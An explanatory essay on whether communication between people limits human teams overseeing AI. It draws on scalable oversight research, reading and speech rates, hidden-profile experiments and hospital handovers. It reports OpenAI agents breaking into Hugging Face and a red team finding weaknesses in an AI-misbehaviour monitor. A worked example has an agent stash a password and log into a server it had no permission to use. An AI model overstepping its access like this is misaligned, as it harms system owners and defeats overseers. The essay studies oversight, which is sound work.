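# Communication bandwidth as a bottleneck for human teams overseeing AI

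## What the bottleneck claim says and what would count against it

Human overseers check what an AI system does and have the power to approve, correct or stop it. They often work in groups, partly because AI systems produce more than one person can check, and partly because few organisations would leave a decision about a risky system to one employee. Overseers in a group have to share information, and people do that slowly. Someone who has studied an AI's behaviour for a week may get ten minutes to brief colleagues on it.

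The bottleneck claim is that the passing of information between people limits human teams overseeing AI. An organisation that believes this will spend money on longer briefings, shared notes and better summaries, while one that rejects it will pay for more reading time, hire specialists or give its overseers more power.

### Committees, red teams and crowds

Committees help decide whether an AI system goes ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. The group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. Under the framework, OpenAI delayed parts of the development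 and release of Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, while staff strengthened and tested the safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

A red team attacks a system to find its faults. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that a two-person red team had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI for misbehaviour. One member worked for METR and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and they spent three weeks on the test.

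On the social network X, Community Notes volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm shows a note widely only if people who normally disagree find it helpful. AI programs have also written notes since September 2025, but only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) first set out this division of labour. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI writer, built by the paper's own team, wrote 52% of the notes that were shown widely in June 2026.

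### From output to decision

Information takes much the same path in all three groups. Someone reads the AI's output, forms a judgement about it and tells others. The group combines what it has heard, and someone acts. In Community Notes, contributors share their judgements in a few clicks and an algorithm combines them. In a company, it can take weeks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, outside research, expert consultation, monitoring after release and incident investigations among the sources for a risk assessment, and someone has to condense all of that before the leadership can decide.

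An investigation in the summer of 2026 illustrates how much more text AI agents can produce than people can read. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text averaging roughly three quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about a hundred hours to read two million tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, and spot-checked what they could. The checking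 was hard because a single message made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. OpenAI could redact non-public information before publication, and the investigation did not cover its plans for fixing the problem.

The three people worked in one building and could talk all day, but they could not do enough reading. This is only one case, with a tiny team, but it shows why communication between team members needs to be measured separately before anyone calls it the bottleneck.

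Bandwidth is how much information passes from one person to another in a given time, expressed in bits per second where someone has measured it. Loss is the decision-relevant information that the sender had but the receiver does not end up with. Delay is the time between one person learning something and another being able to use it. A channel can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. For example, a two-hundred-page report carries a lot of information but arrives late, and its readers may still miss the paragraph relevant to their decision.

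A bottleneck is the step whose improvement would most improve the group's final decision, with the other steps held fixed. A slow step is not necessarily the bottleneck. If a committee spends most of its week in meetings but another hour of talk would not change what it decides, its bottleneck is elsewhere. Because a large improvement to one step will usually help more than a small improvement to another, a fair comparison assumes the same amount of money or time is spent on each step.

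### Scalable oversight, amplification and debate

Much of the evidence on this question comes from research on scalable oversight, which seeks methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early experiment in which people answered exam questions and timed questions about long texts with help from an unreliable AI chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they had without it.

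Amplification splits a hard question into parts, has people or AI assistants answer the parts, and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues proposed an iterated version in 2018 as a way to train AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in this version, the combined answers to easier subquestions become the training signal for the hard question.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed the same year, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that a person can follow an argument about a claim they could not have checked from scratch. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the human in debate as a passive judge, in contrast to schemes where the person can step in.

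Both methods can limit how much of the evidence reaches the person who decides. Experiments on them are therefore relevant to the bottleneck claim even when only one human takes part, but only by analogy, because the claim is about communication between people.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that communication between people is the main limit on groups that oversee AI, and the weak form is that it is one limit among several.

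The usual argument for the strong form of the claim starts from how little people can say. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) treats limited communication as one of the basic constraints that shaped human thinking, along with short lives and limited computing power. According to *Living Together* (2017), people work out far more than they can pass on at an estimated maximum of 60 bits per second. (One bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss.) But that estimate covers reading as well as talking, so by itself it is as much evidence of a shortage of reading time as of slow communication between colleagues.

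A better argument is that people can read in parallel, but only one person can usefully speak at a time in a meeting. Suppose five reviewers each read for four hours and then meet for one hour. Together they have done twenty hours of reading, and each gets twelve minutes to speak. Fifty reviewers would have done two hundred hours of reading, and each would get seventy-two seconds. Adding reviewers increases how much the team can read, but not the total time for speaking in the meeting. Written notes ease this limit, but someone has to spend time reading them.

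The strong form of the bottleneck claim is most plausible for large groups that must make one joint decision about a lot of material, and least plausible for crowds like Community Notes, whose raters can work without talking to each other.

### The rival limits

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to stay attentive and follow through, and the intention to reduce the risk. Better communication mostly helps with knowledge, so a group with perfect channels could still fail on any of the other three.

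Reading time is the most obvious rival bottleneck. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can review, so reviewers start to trust the output by default and, after enough approval requests, approve by reflex. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recasts oversight as a problem of allocating scarce human attention. On Community Notes, a note needs about ten ratings before it can win wide display, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes had fewer. More discussion among the raters would not supply the missing ratings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but seldom address whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision.

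Memory failures are easy to mistake for communication failures. A reviewer who has forgotten what was on page 40 by the time they reach page 400 will not mention it in the meeting, and to everyone else this looks like a failure to speak up. Better communication between colleagues cannot recover the forgotten fact if no one else knew it.

A lack of expertise can also limit oversight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents may work outside the reviewer's field, and they may also be more capable than the reviewer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests by Engels and colleagues in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, in all four kinds of oversight game tested. If reviewers cannot recognise a fault, communicating more fully helps them little. Adding reviewers who miss the same faults also helps little, which is the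 problem of correlated error.

Conflicting interests can also keep information out of a report, even when the channel has room for it. METR was unusually open about this pressure. Its investigators wrote that they knew a harsh account might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

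Finally, even well-informed overseers may lack the authority to act. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that AI companies keep discretion at key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation.

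### Five reviewers and one fault

Suppose an agent has left a log of 1,000 pages, and five reviewers, including Ana and Ben, read 200 pages each. On page 150, which Ana reads, the agent copies a password into a shared folder, apparently as a backup. On page 830, which Ben reads, a program takes a password from that folder and logs in to a server the agent had no permission to use. The first entry looks harmless, and the second looks like a routine login unless you know where the password came from.

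The group stops the agent only if several things go right. Ana and Ben must each notice and remember their entry (probability *r* for each), and each must get it across to the others (*m* for each). Somebody must then see that the two entries add up to a break-in (*k*), and the group must be able to act on it (*a*). If these chances are independent, the probability of success is

$$P = r^2 \, m^2 \, k \, a$$

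The squares appear because both halves of the evidence have to get across. If each half has a 30% chance of getting across, both get across only 9% of the time.

Here are three teams with invented numbers. In each of them *a* is 0.9.

| Team | *r* | *m* | *k* | Success now | With perfect telling | With perfect reading | With perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of channel | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4% | 40% | 6% | 5% |
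| Short of reading time | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4% | 6% | 40% | 5% |
| Short of judgement | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4% | 6% | 6% | 37% |

All three teams fail about 96% of the time. An outside observer couldn't tell them apart, but only the first would benefit much from wider channels. A high failure rate among teams with split evidence therefore doesn't prove the bottleneck claim. If *a* were zero, every percentage in the table would also be zero.

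The table overstates the benefit of the wider channel, because Ana does not know that the password matters. To be sure of passing it on, she has to mention everything odd she saw, perhaps forty things instead of picking five. If all five reviewers do the same, the meeting has two hundred items to get through, and the team runs short of listening time instead of reading time.

The team could also do better without improving its communication. If both pages had been in Ana's share, the team with the limited channel would have reached the same 40%, assuming she could communicate an obvious break-in. But nobody knows beforehand which pages belong together. Alternatively, all five could read the whole log. Each would then have a 45% chance of spotting the break-in alone, and at least one would spot it about 95% of the time if their lapses were independent, which is a generous assumption. Allowing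 for *a* reduces that to 85%, still more than double what a perfect channel achieves, but it takes five times the reading hours. Whether this is the better investment depends on what the perfect channel would have cost.

### What the evidence would have to look like

The cleanest test of the strong form would give groups a fixed number of hours and vary how they use them. If the strong form is right, moving an hour from reading to communicating should usually improve the decision, and improve it more than putting the same resources into training or extra reviewers. The advantage should grow with the size of the group. Investigators could also reconstruct real failures, asking of each missed fault whether anyone read the relevant passage, whether the reader thought it mattered, whether the others heard about it, and whether anyone could have acted. If the strong form is right, they should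 usually find that someone noticed the problem but the others didn't hear about it. Psychologists study a similar failure in what they call hidden profiles, where the best option is apparent only when members combine facts that each holds alone.

The strong form of the claim is that communication bandwidth is the main limit across many groups, so a few counterexamples would not be enough to refute it. It would count against the claim if oversight usually failed before communication, because nobody read the material or the reader misunderstood it, or after communication, because everyone heard the warning but nobody could act on it. It would also count against the claim if a single overseer with all the evidence failed about as often as a group that has to share it.

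*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that in debate experiments, debate helped judges who lacked information that the AI systems had, but judges gained little once they had it too, and further rounds of argument did not help. If people in groups behave the same way, more communication should help when members have read different material and be mostly unhelpful when they have all read the same material. Direct evidence is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks, so much of the case for the bottleneck claim has to come from older research on teams.

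The weak form is much harder to refute, and it is close to trivial if any loss counts as evidence for it. To be a substantive claim, it has to predict that removing the loss would change a noticeable share of decisions. Researchers could test this by giving the members of many groups each other's complete notes and enough time to read them. If the groups then decided no better, even when the evidence had been split between members, the weak form would be wrong too.

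## How fast people take in and pass on information, and what is lost

Most estimates of how fast people speak, read, listen and act lie between about 3 and 50 bits per second. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as information.

### Bits per second

In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that all convey about 39 bits per second, because speakers of languages that pack more information into each syllable produce fewer syllables per second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research centre (CNRS), gives densities from 5 to 8 bits per syllable. At 5 bits, the next syllable is as hard to guess as a pick from 32 equally likely ones, and at 8 bits, as hard as a pick from 256. At 39 bits per second, that is nearly eight syllables per second in the least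 dense languages and about five in the densest.

A listener who has followed the conversation so far has fewer candidates to choose from. "Protein" is a surprising word on its own, but much less so at the end of a sentence about why people should eat fish. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, took this into account. They measured the information in a word *w*, given its context *C*, as

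$$-\log_2 p(w \mid C)$$

so a word with a one-in-two chance of coming next carries 1 bit and a word with a one-in-sixteen chance carries 4. A language model estimated the probabilities from the preceding 128 tokens, which is more than half a minute of talk. Across 54,958 uninterrupted twelve-word sequences from recorded English conversations, speakers averaged 4.04 bits per word and 13.21 bits per second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.

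The true figure is lower if people predict each other better than the model does, and higher if listeners' attention wanders. The estimate is an average for casual talk, and Bergey and DeDeo warn against reading it as a limit on speech. Even so, most of the difference from 39 arises because the same sentence carries fewer bits to someone who already knows what it is likely to be about.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated the information rate of human behaviour. They based this on how many different actions a person could carry out in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five letters a word and about one bit a letter (English is very predictable), that is 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfold inspects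 the cube for about 5.5 seconds to learn which of roughly $2^{65}$ arrangements it is in, which gives about 12 bits per second. Memory champions memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second and strings of binary digits at 5.

Ten bits per second is a rough order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. A narrower task can give a lower number. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) reports 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control people use to select what to process.

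The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister left out most of what the nervous system does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises their view that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of our neurons. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand or to catch themselves after tripping would give a vastly higher rate. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Reading a log and briefing a committee are conscious tasks, so the objection makes little difference here.

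A bigger problem with applying these numbers to oversight is that bits measure how unpredictable a message is, not how useful it is. A colleague reading out random digits would transmit more bits per word than one saying that the agent has stolen a password.

The rate also depends on whether people are speaking their first language. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* compared native and second-language speakers of English, French and Spanish on the same texts. The second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables for the same text, so they conveyed substantially less of it per second. An international review panel that works in English will be slowed somewhat when members speak it as a second language.

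### Reading time and telling time

Words per minute are easier to use when planning a review. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. The popular figure of 300 came partly from tests on short or easy passages.

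Suppose an agent has produced a log of 750,000 words, roughly a million tokens. (Many of the transcripts that METR's investigators faced in the Hugging Face case were longer.) Reading it once takes

$$\frac{750{,}000}{238} \approx 3{,}151 \text{ minutes} \approx 52.5 \text{ hours}$$

Someone who reads 300 words a minute needs 42 hours, and someone who reads 175 needs 71. These times may be too low, because commands and error messages are not ordinary prose and the reviewer has to remember them. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put reading to learn at 200 words a minute and reading to memorise at 138, which would raise the 42 hours to 62 or 91. Brysbaert found no evidence for such distinct speeds, apart from the difference between reading and scanning, so the higher totals suggest that review could take longer but are not firm estimates. Scanning at Carver's 650 words a minute would take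 19 hours, but people scan for words they have chosen beforehand, and a reviewer often doesn't know which words to look for. Nobody reads more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

The reviewer then gives a colleague a 300-word spoken report. At 160 words a minute, which Zheng and Meister cite as a comfortable pace for an instructional talk, the report takes just under two minutes. Reading the log took about 1,700 times as long.

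Pointing at the problem can be even quicker. If the log fills 1,000 pages, like the one Ana and Ben's team had to review, naming one page takes about 10 bits, or about a second at Zheng and Meister's rate. Naming the pair of pages that together reveal the break-in takes about 19 bits, or two seconds. But there are 499,500 possible pairs, and checking them all at a minute each would take more than 8,000 hours. Good reviewers follow hunches instead of checking every pair, but someone still has to have the right hunch before there is anything to report.

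So choosing what to report is much harder than sending it. A page number alone would not persuade a committee. Members who want to see for themselves have to read the surrounding pages, which adds reading time.

The balance shifts as the team grows. Let *n* reviewers split a log of *L* words evenly, and let each of them then give the whole team a spoken report of *r* words. Reading takes each person $L/(n\,v_{\text{read}})$ minutes, and the meeting takes $n\,r/v_{\text{say}}$, where the two *v*'s are the speeds of reading and speaking. The two times are equal when

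$$n = \sqrt{\frac{L}{r}\cdot\frac{v_{\text{say}}}{v_{\text{read}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{750{,}000}{300}\cdot\frac{160}{238}} \approx 41$$

| Reviewers | Reading time for each | Time to hear a 300-word report from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 10.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 41 | 77 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 100 | 32 minutes | 3 hours 8 minutes |

Few organisations would put 41 people on one log, but if reviewers can't tell what matters, a much smaller team can spend longer listening than reading. If the team mentions 200 oddities to be on the safe side, and each takes 300 words to explain, the meeting lasts six and a quarter hours. That is shorter than each person's reading time with five reviewers, but longer with nine.

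This supports the bottleneck claim, at least for larger teams. But the meeting is long because nobody knew what to leave out, and faster speech would only partly help. Written notes help somewhat, since people read faster than they comfortably listen. Each person would need a little over four hours to read the 200 items. AI-written summaries could shorten both the log and the notes, if the team can trust them.

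### What each check costs

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argues that oversight is mainly a matter of how much human time it takes to check each action. In the case he has in mind, a person could eventually understand any one of an AI's actions, but there are too many for people to spend that long on each. He considers this case more central than the one people writing about scalable oversight often have in mind, in which an action is too subtle for any human to understand. On his view, better oversight methods would let people check an action equally well in less time, or better in the same time.

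Shlegeris argues that a developer has to decide how much labour to spend reviewing each action, and that the amount will be far below the whole project's budget. He also expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would pass a review that used the whole project's budget, but very plausible that it would pass the review it actually receives.

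A reviewer with 40 hours to check 10,000 actions has about 14 seconds per action, enough time to read 57 words. The reviewer could instead spend nearly five minutes on each of 500 actions and leave the other 9,500 unread. Neither option is attractive, and better communication with colleagues would not change that.

Shlegeris distinguishes how many checks a team has the resources to make from how late the verdicts arrive. Late verdicts are a problem when an agent has to wait for permission, or when developers want to use them in training that is still running. Handing a case to a colleague makes both problems worse, because the check takes up the colleague's time too and the agent waits longer.

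The argument works best where a person can judge an action mostly on its own. A reviewer can often judge a proposed change to a program by looking at the new code, the tests and the purpose of the change. A single left turn by a maze-solving AI makes sense only as part of its whole route. Copying a password into a shared folder is more like the left turn, because spending more time on that action may not help a reviewer who never sees the login 680 pages later. Shlegeris's premise will also hold less well as AI systems surpass the people who review them, because there will be more actions that reviewers can't understand in the time available.

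### What a chain of people loses

The person who decides often hears about the log at third or fourth hand. Information theory has a result about this, the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be what the agent did, *Y* the first reader's notes, and *Z* a summary that a manager writes from the notes alone. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the notes reduces uncertainty about what the agent did. Then

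$$X \to Y \to Z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The summary can't contain more information about the agent's behaviour than the notes did, however skilfully the manager rewrites them. It contains as much only if the manager keeps everything in the notes that is relevant to the question.

The inequality does not prevent the manager from understanding the notes better than the person who took them, or from recognising a break-in where the first reader saw two routine entries. A summary with less information may also be more useful to someone who has only ten minutes. The inequality applies only if the manager relies on the notes alone. A manager who opens the log, or asks another person who has read it, can recover what the notes left out.

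Suppose the first reader knows 40 relevant facts, and each person passes on 80% of what they received. After *k* handovers, $40 \times 0.8^k$ facts are left:

| Handovers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts left | 40 | 32 | 26 | 20 | 16 | 13 |

Even if each person in a chain passes on 80% of the facts they receive, only about a third of the facts remain after five handovers. If the decision depends on two particular facts, and people drop facts independently of one another, both survive three handovers only 26% of the time and five handovers 11% of the time. To have 80% of the facts left after five handovers, each person would have to pass on about 96%.

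Psychologists study how information passes from person to person through serial reproduction, in which one person hears a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) ran chains of six with 311 people in Dallas, Edinburgh and Nottingham. Some chains were all autistic, some all non-autistic and some mixed, and each passed on one fictional and one factual text. The researchers scored every retelling out of 30. In their fitted curves, the score falls by about nine points from the first person to the sixth for the fictional story (5.29 points per unit of the natural logarithm of position) and by about eight for the factual text.

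On that curve, the fictional story loses nearly four points at the first handover and only about one at the fifth. The losses shrink faster than they would if each person kept the same share of what they received, probably because the details that survive the first retellings are easy to remember. This is only mildly reassuring for oversight, since the detail that reveals a fault may be a dull one that people forget early.

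Crompton and colleagues found no greater loss in the mixed chains than in the others. They had expected the mixed chains to lose more, as happened in an earlier study with 72 people. Non-autistic chains reported better rapport but had no overall advantage in passing on the text.

People in real teams rarely get information from only one other person, and this affects what they learn and pass on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on passing information from person to person, cites a study in which people learned better from two demonstrators once each than from one demonstrator twice. *It happened to a friend of a friend* studied how people attribute rumours, often inaccurately, to a credible friend of a friend. In a model using transmission rates from the paper's experiments, this attribution could not spread when each person heard from only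 one other, but it could persist over long chains when each heard from three.

The 80% chain improves just as much if everyone hears from three people in the previous round. As long as those people's lapses are independent, each fact still reaches about 99% of people however long the chain gets. This redundancy requires three times as many conversations, and it can also preserve false information, as it often did in the rumour study.

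### Hospital handovers

Doctors face a version of the log problem at every change of shift, when someone who has watched a ward all night has a few minutes to tell a colleague about it. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* identifies communication breakdown as the leading root cause of the "sentinel events" (unexpected deaths and serious harm) reported to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Hospitals choose what to report and how to explain it, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

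I-PASS is a programme for improving these handovers. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the essentials. Starmer and colleagues introduced it in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada and compared error rates before and after. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. Before the change, there were about 24 errors and four cases of preventable harm per 100 admissions.

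If the handovers caused the whole improvement, better communication prevented nearly a quarter of the errors. That would be good evidence for the weak form of the bottleneck claim in hospitals, but it doesn't settle the strong form. The programme can't have removed every communication failure, so some of the remaining 77% of errors may also be due to communication. Because the hospitals introduced training, the mnemonic and an electronic tool together, it's hard to say which part helped. Young doctors may also gain more than their seniors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* calls the benefits for doctors in training clear but raises the question of whether experienced physicians would keep using the tool.

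Better handovers don't always measurably improve patients' health. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of nine quality measures were notably better, but readmissions, urinary infections and blood clots had not changed significantly. Those outcomes may depend little on the handover, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Either way, a team can't assume that a fuller report has improved the decision.

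*Impact of Education on Trauma Patients’ Handover Quality* describes a before-and-after study of 52 handover sessions covering 438 trauma patients. The hospital taught staff what to say and gave them a checklist. The share of patients whom staff did not hand over at all fell from 18% to 6%, and the share whose handover covered at least nine of ten required items rose from 7.5% to 63.6%. The average handover took only about 22 seconds longer, increasing from 1.22 to 1.58 minutes.

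Most of the missing information would have fitted into the handover conversation, but the staff needed to know which ten things to mention. A checklist can supply those items on a trauma ward because the incoming doctor needs much the same information every night. Overseers of AI agents can list the faults they have seen before, but a list is less help with a new one. If the important facts are of an unfamiliar kind, AI oversight will probably gain less from structured handovers than hospitals did.

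### Would a faster link help?

Elon Musk has said that the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is to create a high-bandwidth connection between people and AI, because communicating through one's fingers is "just too slow". A similar link between colleagues would seem to be the most direct way to speed up their communication.

Zheng and Meister predict that a brain-computer interface would let Musk exchange information with a computer at only about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome this limit.

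Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities that people tend to lump together as bandwidth: the capacity of the device, such as its number of channels and its resolution; how many distinct brain states a computer can identify from the signal; and how fast a person can form, choose and confirm something they want to express. Adding electrodes directly raises the device's capacity, but it raises the rate of expression only until the person's own speed becomes the limit.

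Jiang argues that early gains can be large, above all for people who can't speak or move, but expects much smaller returns from increases of several orders of magnitude. A decoder might pick up a word that someone is considering but will not say, or an action they are about to cancel, so the person still has to decide whether to endorse it. This matters especially in oversight, because colleagues need to know that a warning is the reviewer's considered judgement and not a passing suspicion. Jiang draws on existing research, without a new experiment, and leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings that a device could tap.

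Existing devices can read brain signals faster than people can use them to communicate. *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, a 2019 study using electrodes on the scalp, extracted an average of 701 bits a minute from people's brain signals, but they could control a computer at only 183 bits a minute. The best participant's signal yielded 1,262 bits a minute and the worst participant's 364, but their rates of control were 200 and 153. Much of this limit on control came from the set-up, which had 32 targets and allowed 1.5 seconds per selection, so nobody could exceed 200 bits a minute and the result doesn't measure a limit of the mind.

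For healthy people, ordinary tools are still hard to beat with a brain-computer interface. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second for a headset in pointing tasks, against 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse. Implants do better. Zheng and Meister cite one that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, a remarkable result for someone who can't speak, but about half the speed of a good typist.

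Even a perfect link for sending information would save the lone reviewer only two minutes out of 52 hours. In a team of 100, it could in principle save three hours of meeting time, but only if the listeners could also absorb the reports faster. To save most of the 52 hours, a device would have to get the contents of the log into the reviewer's head faster than reading does. Jiang argues that nobody could install a physical skill such as piano playing this way, because the body has to learn it too, but treats writing facts and abstract concepts directly into the brain as a separate question.

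## Why groups fail to combine what their members separately know

Someone preparing a briefing has to guess what colleagues already know. If everyone guesses badly, they can spend a meeting on facts nobody needed to hear. Psychologists study this failure with the hidden profile, a group task in which each member's facts point to a wrong option and the group can identify the best one only by combining what its members know.

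### A choice that looks wrong to everyone

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives the example of three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
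| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| All three together | seven | four |

Each of the three members knows three reasons for A and four for B, so they all arrive preferring B and would choose it unanimously if they voted immediately. A release committee could easily get into this position if its members had all read the same four reassuring test results and each had also seen two worrying ones that the others hadn't.

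Stasser and Titus tested whether discussion lets groups combine what their members separately know. Students in groups of four chose among three invented candidates for student president, each described by 16 facts. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student had read all the facts, 83% of the 18 groups chose the best candidate. When each student saw only two of the best candidate's eight good points, 18% of 38 groups chose him, even though the researchers had warned the students that other members might have different information.

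In both versions of the task with split facts, fewer students preferred the best candidate after the discussion than before it. His support fell from 25% to 20% in one version and from 21% to 17% in the other. All seven groups that chose him included at least two people who had favoured him before the discussion.

One reason is simple probability. If each of four people independently mentions any fact they know with probability *p*, the group hears a private fact with probability *p* and a shared one with probability

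$$s = 1 - (1-p)^4$$

If each member of a four-person group independently has a one-in-three chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 80% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 33% of the time. Groups also miss facts because, according to Stasser and Titus, people tend to mention those that support the option they already prefer.

The difference between 83% and 18% is weaker support for the bottleneck claim than it looks. Besides improving communication, giving everyone all the facts beforehand changes which option people prefer when the discussion starts and gives several people a chance to remember each fact.

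### What matters more than the amount of talk

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The correlation with performance was 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member knew, and 0.32 for openness, meaning broad discussion of the work regardless of who already knew what.

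The advantage of sharing private facts over openness may be smaller than it appears from those numbers. Studies of private facts tended to use temporary groups and tasks in which the facts determine the answer, while studies of openness relied more on existing teams' self-reports. On objective measures such as profits or simulation scores, the correlation was 0.24 for sharing private facts, based on only two studies, and 0.22 for openness.

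Groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on private ones. Teams also shared more when their members were similar, or when more of them could have found the answer alone, so the teams with the most to gain from sharing tended to share the least. This is a problem for a review panel whose members were chosen because they know different things.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that decision quality in those studies correlated at 0.56 with how much of the private information the group brought up, but at only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on it. Mentioning private facts was therefore more closely tied to good decisions than dwelling on them. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found much the same when groups of three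 had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked mostly about what everyone knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the decision.

Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues (2018), in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, used 150 results from earlier research to compare the quality of communication with its frequency. Quality correlated with performance at 0.36 and frequency at 0.19. The strongest correlation, 0.52, was for "information elaboration", or how thoroughly members contribute and use information. The correlation for message counts was 0.15.

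Teams that communicate more perform only slightly better, which is weak evidence that most teams are not short of bandwidth. It is weak because teams in trouble may talk more, and a team can send many messages without passing on much information. Still, the small difference makes a general policy of longer meetings hard to defend.

A slower channel may even help. Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams*, pooled 94 studies and found that communicating through technology increased the sharing of private facts but reduced openness. They had expected the increase because typing takes longer than speaking, so people leave out what everyone knows, and a written record makes repetition unnecessary. However, only a little reliance on technology improved sharing, and heavy reliance hindered it.

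### Forgotten and misremembered facts

In a typical hidden-profile experiment, the researchers take away the fact sheets before the discussion. A group can therefore fail even if its members say everything they remember. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, separated the effects of memory from those of discussion by letting groups keep their sheets in some rounds.

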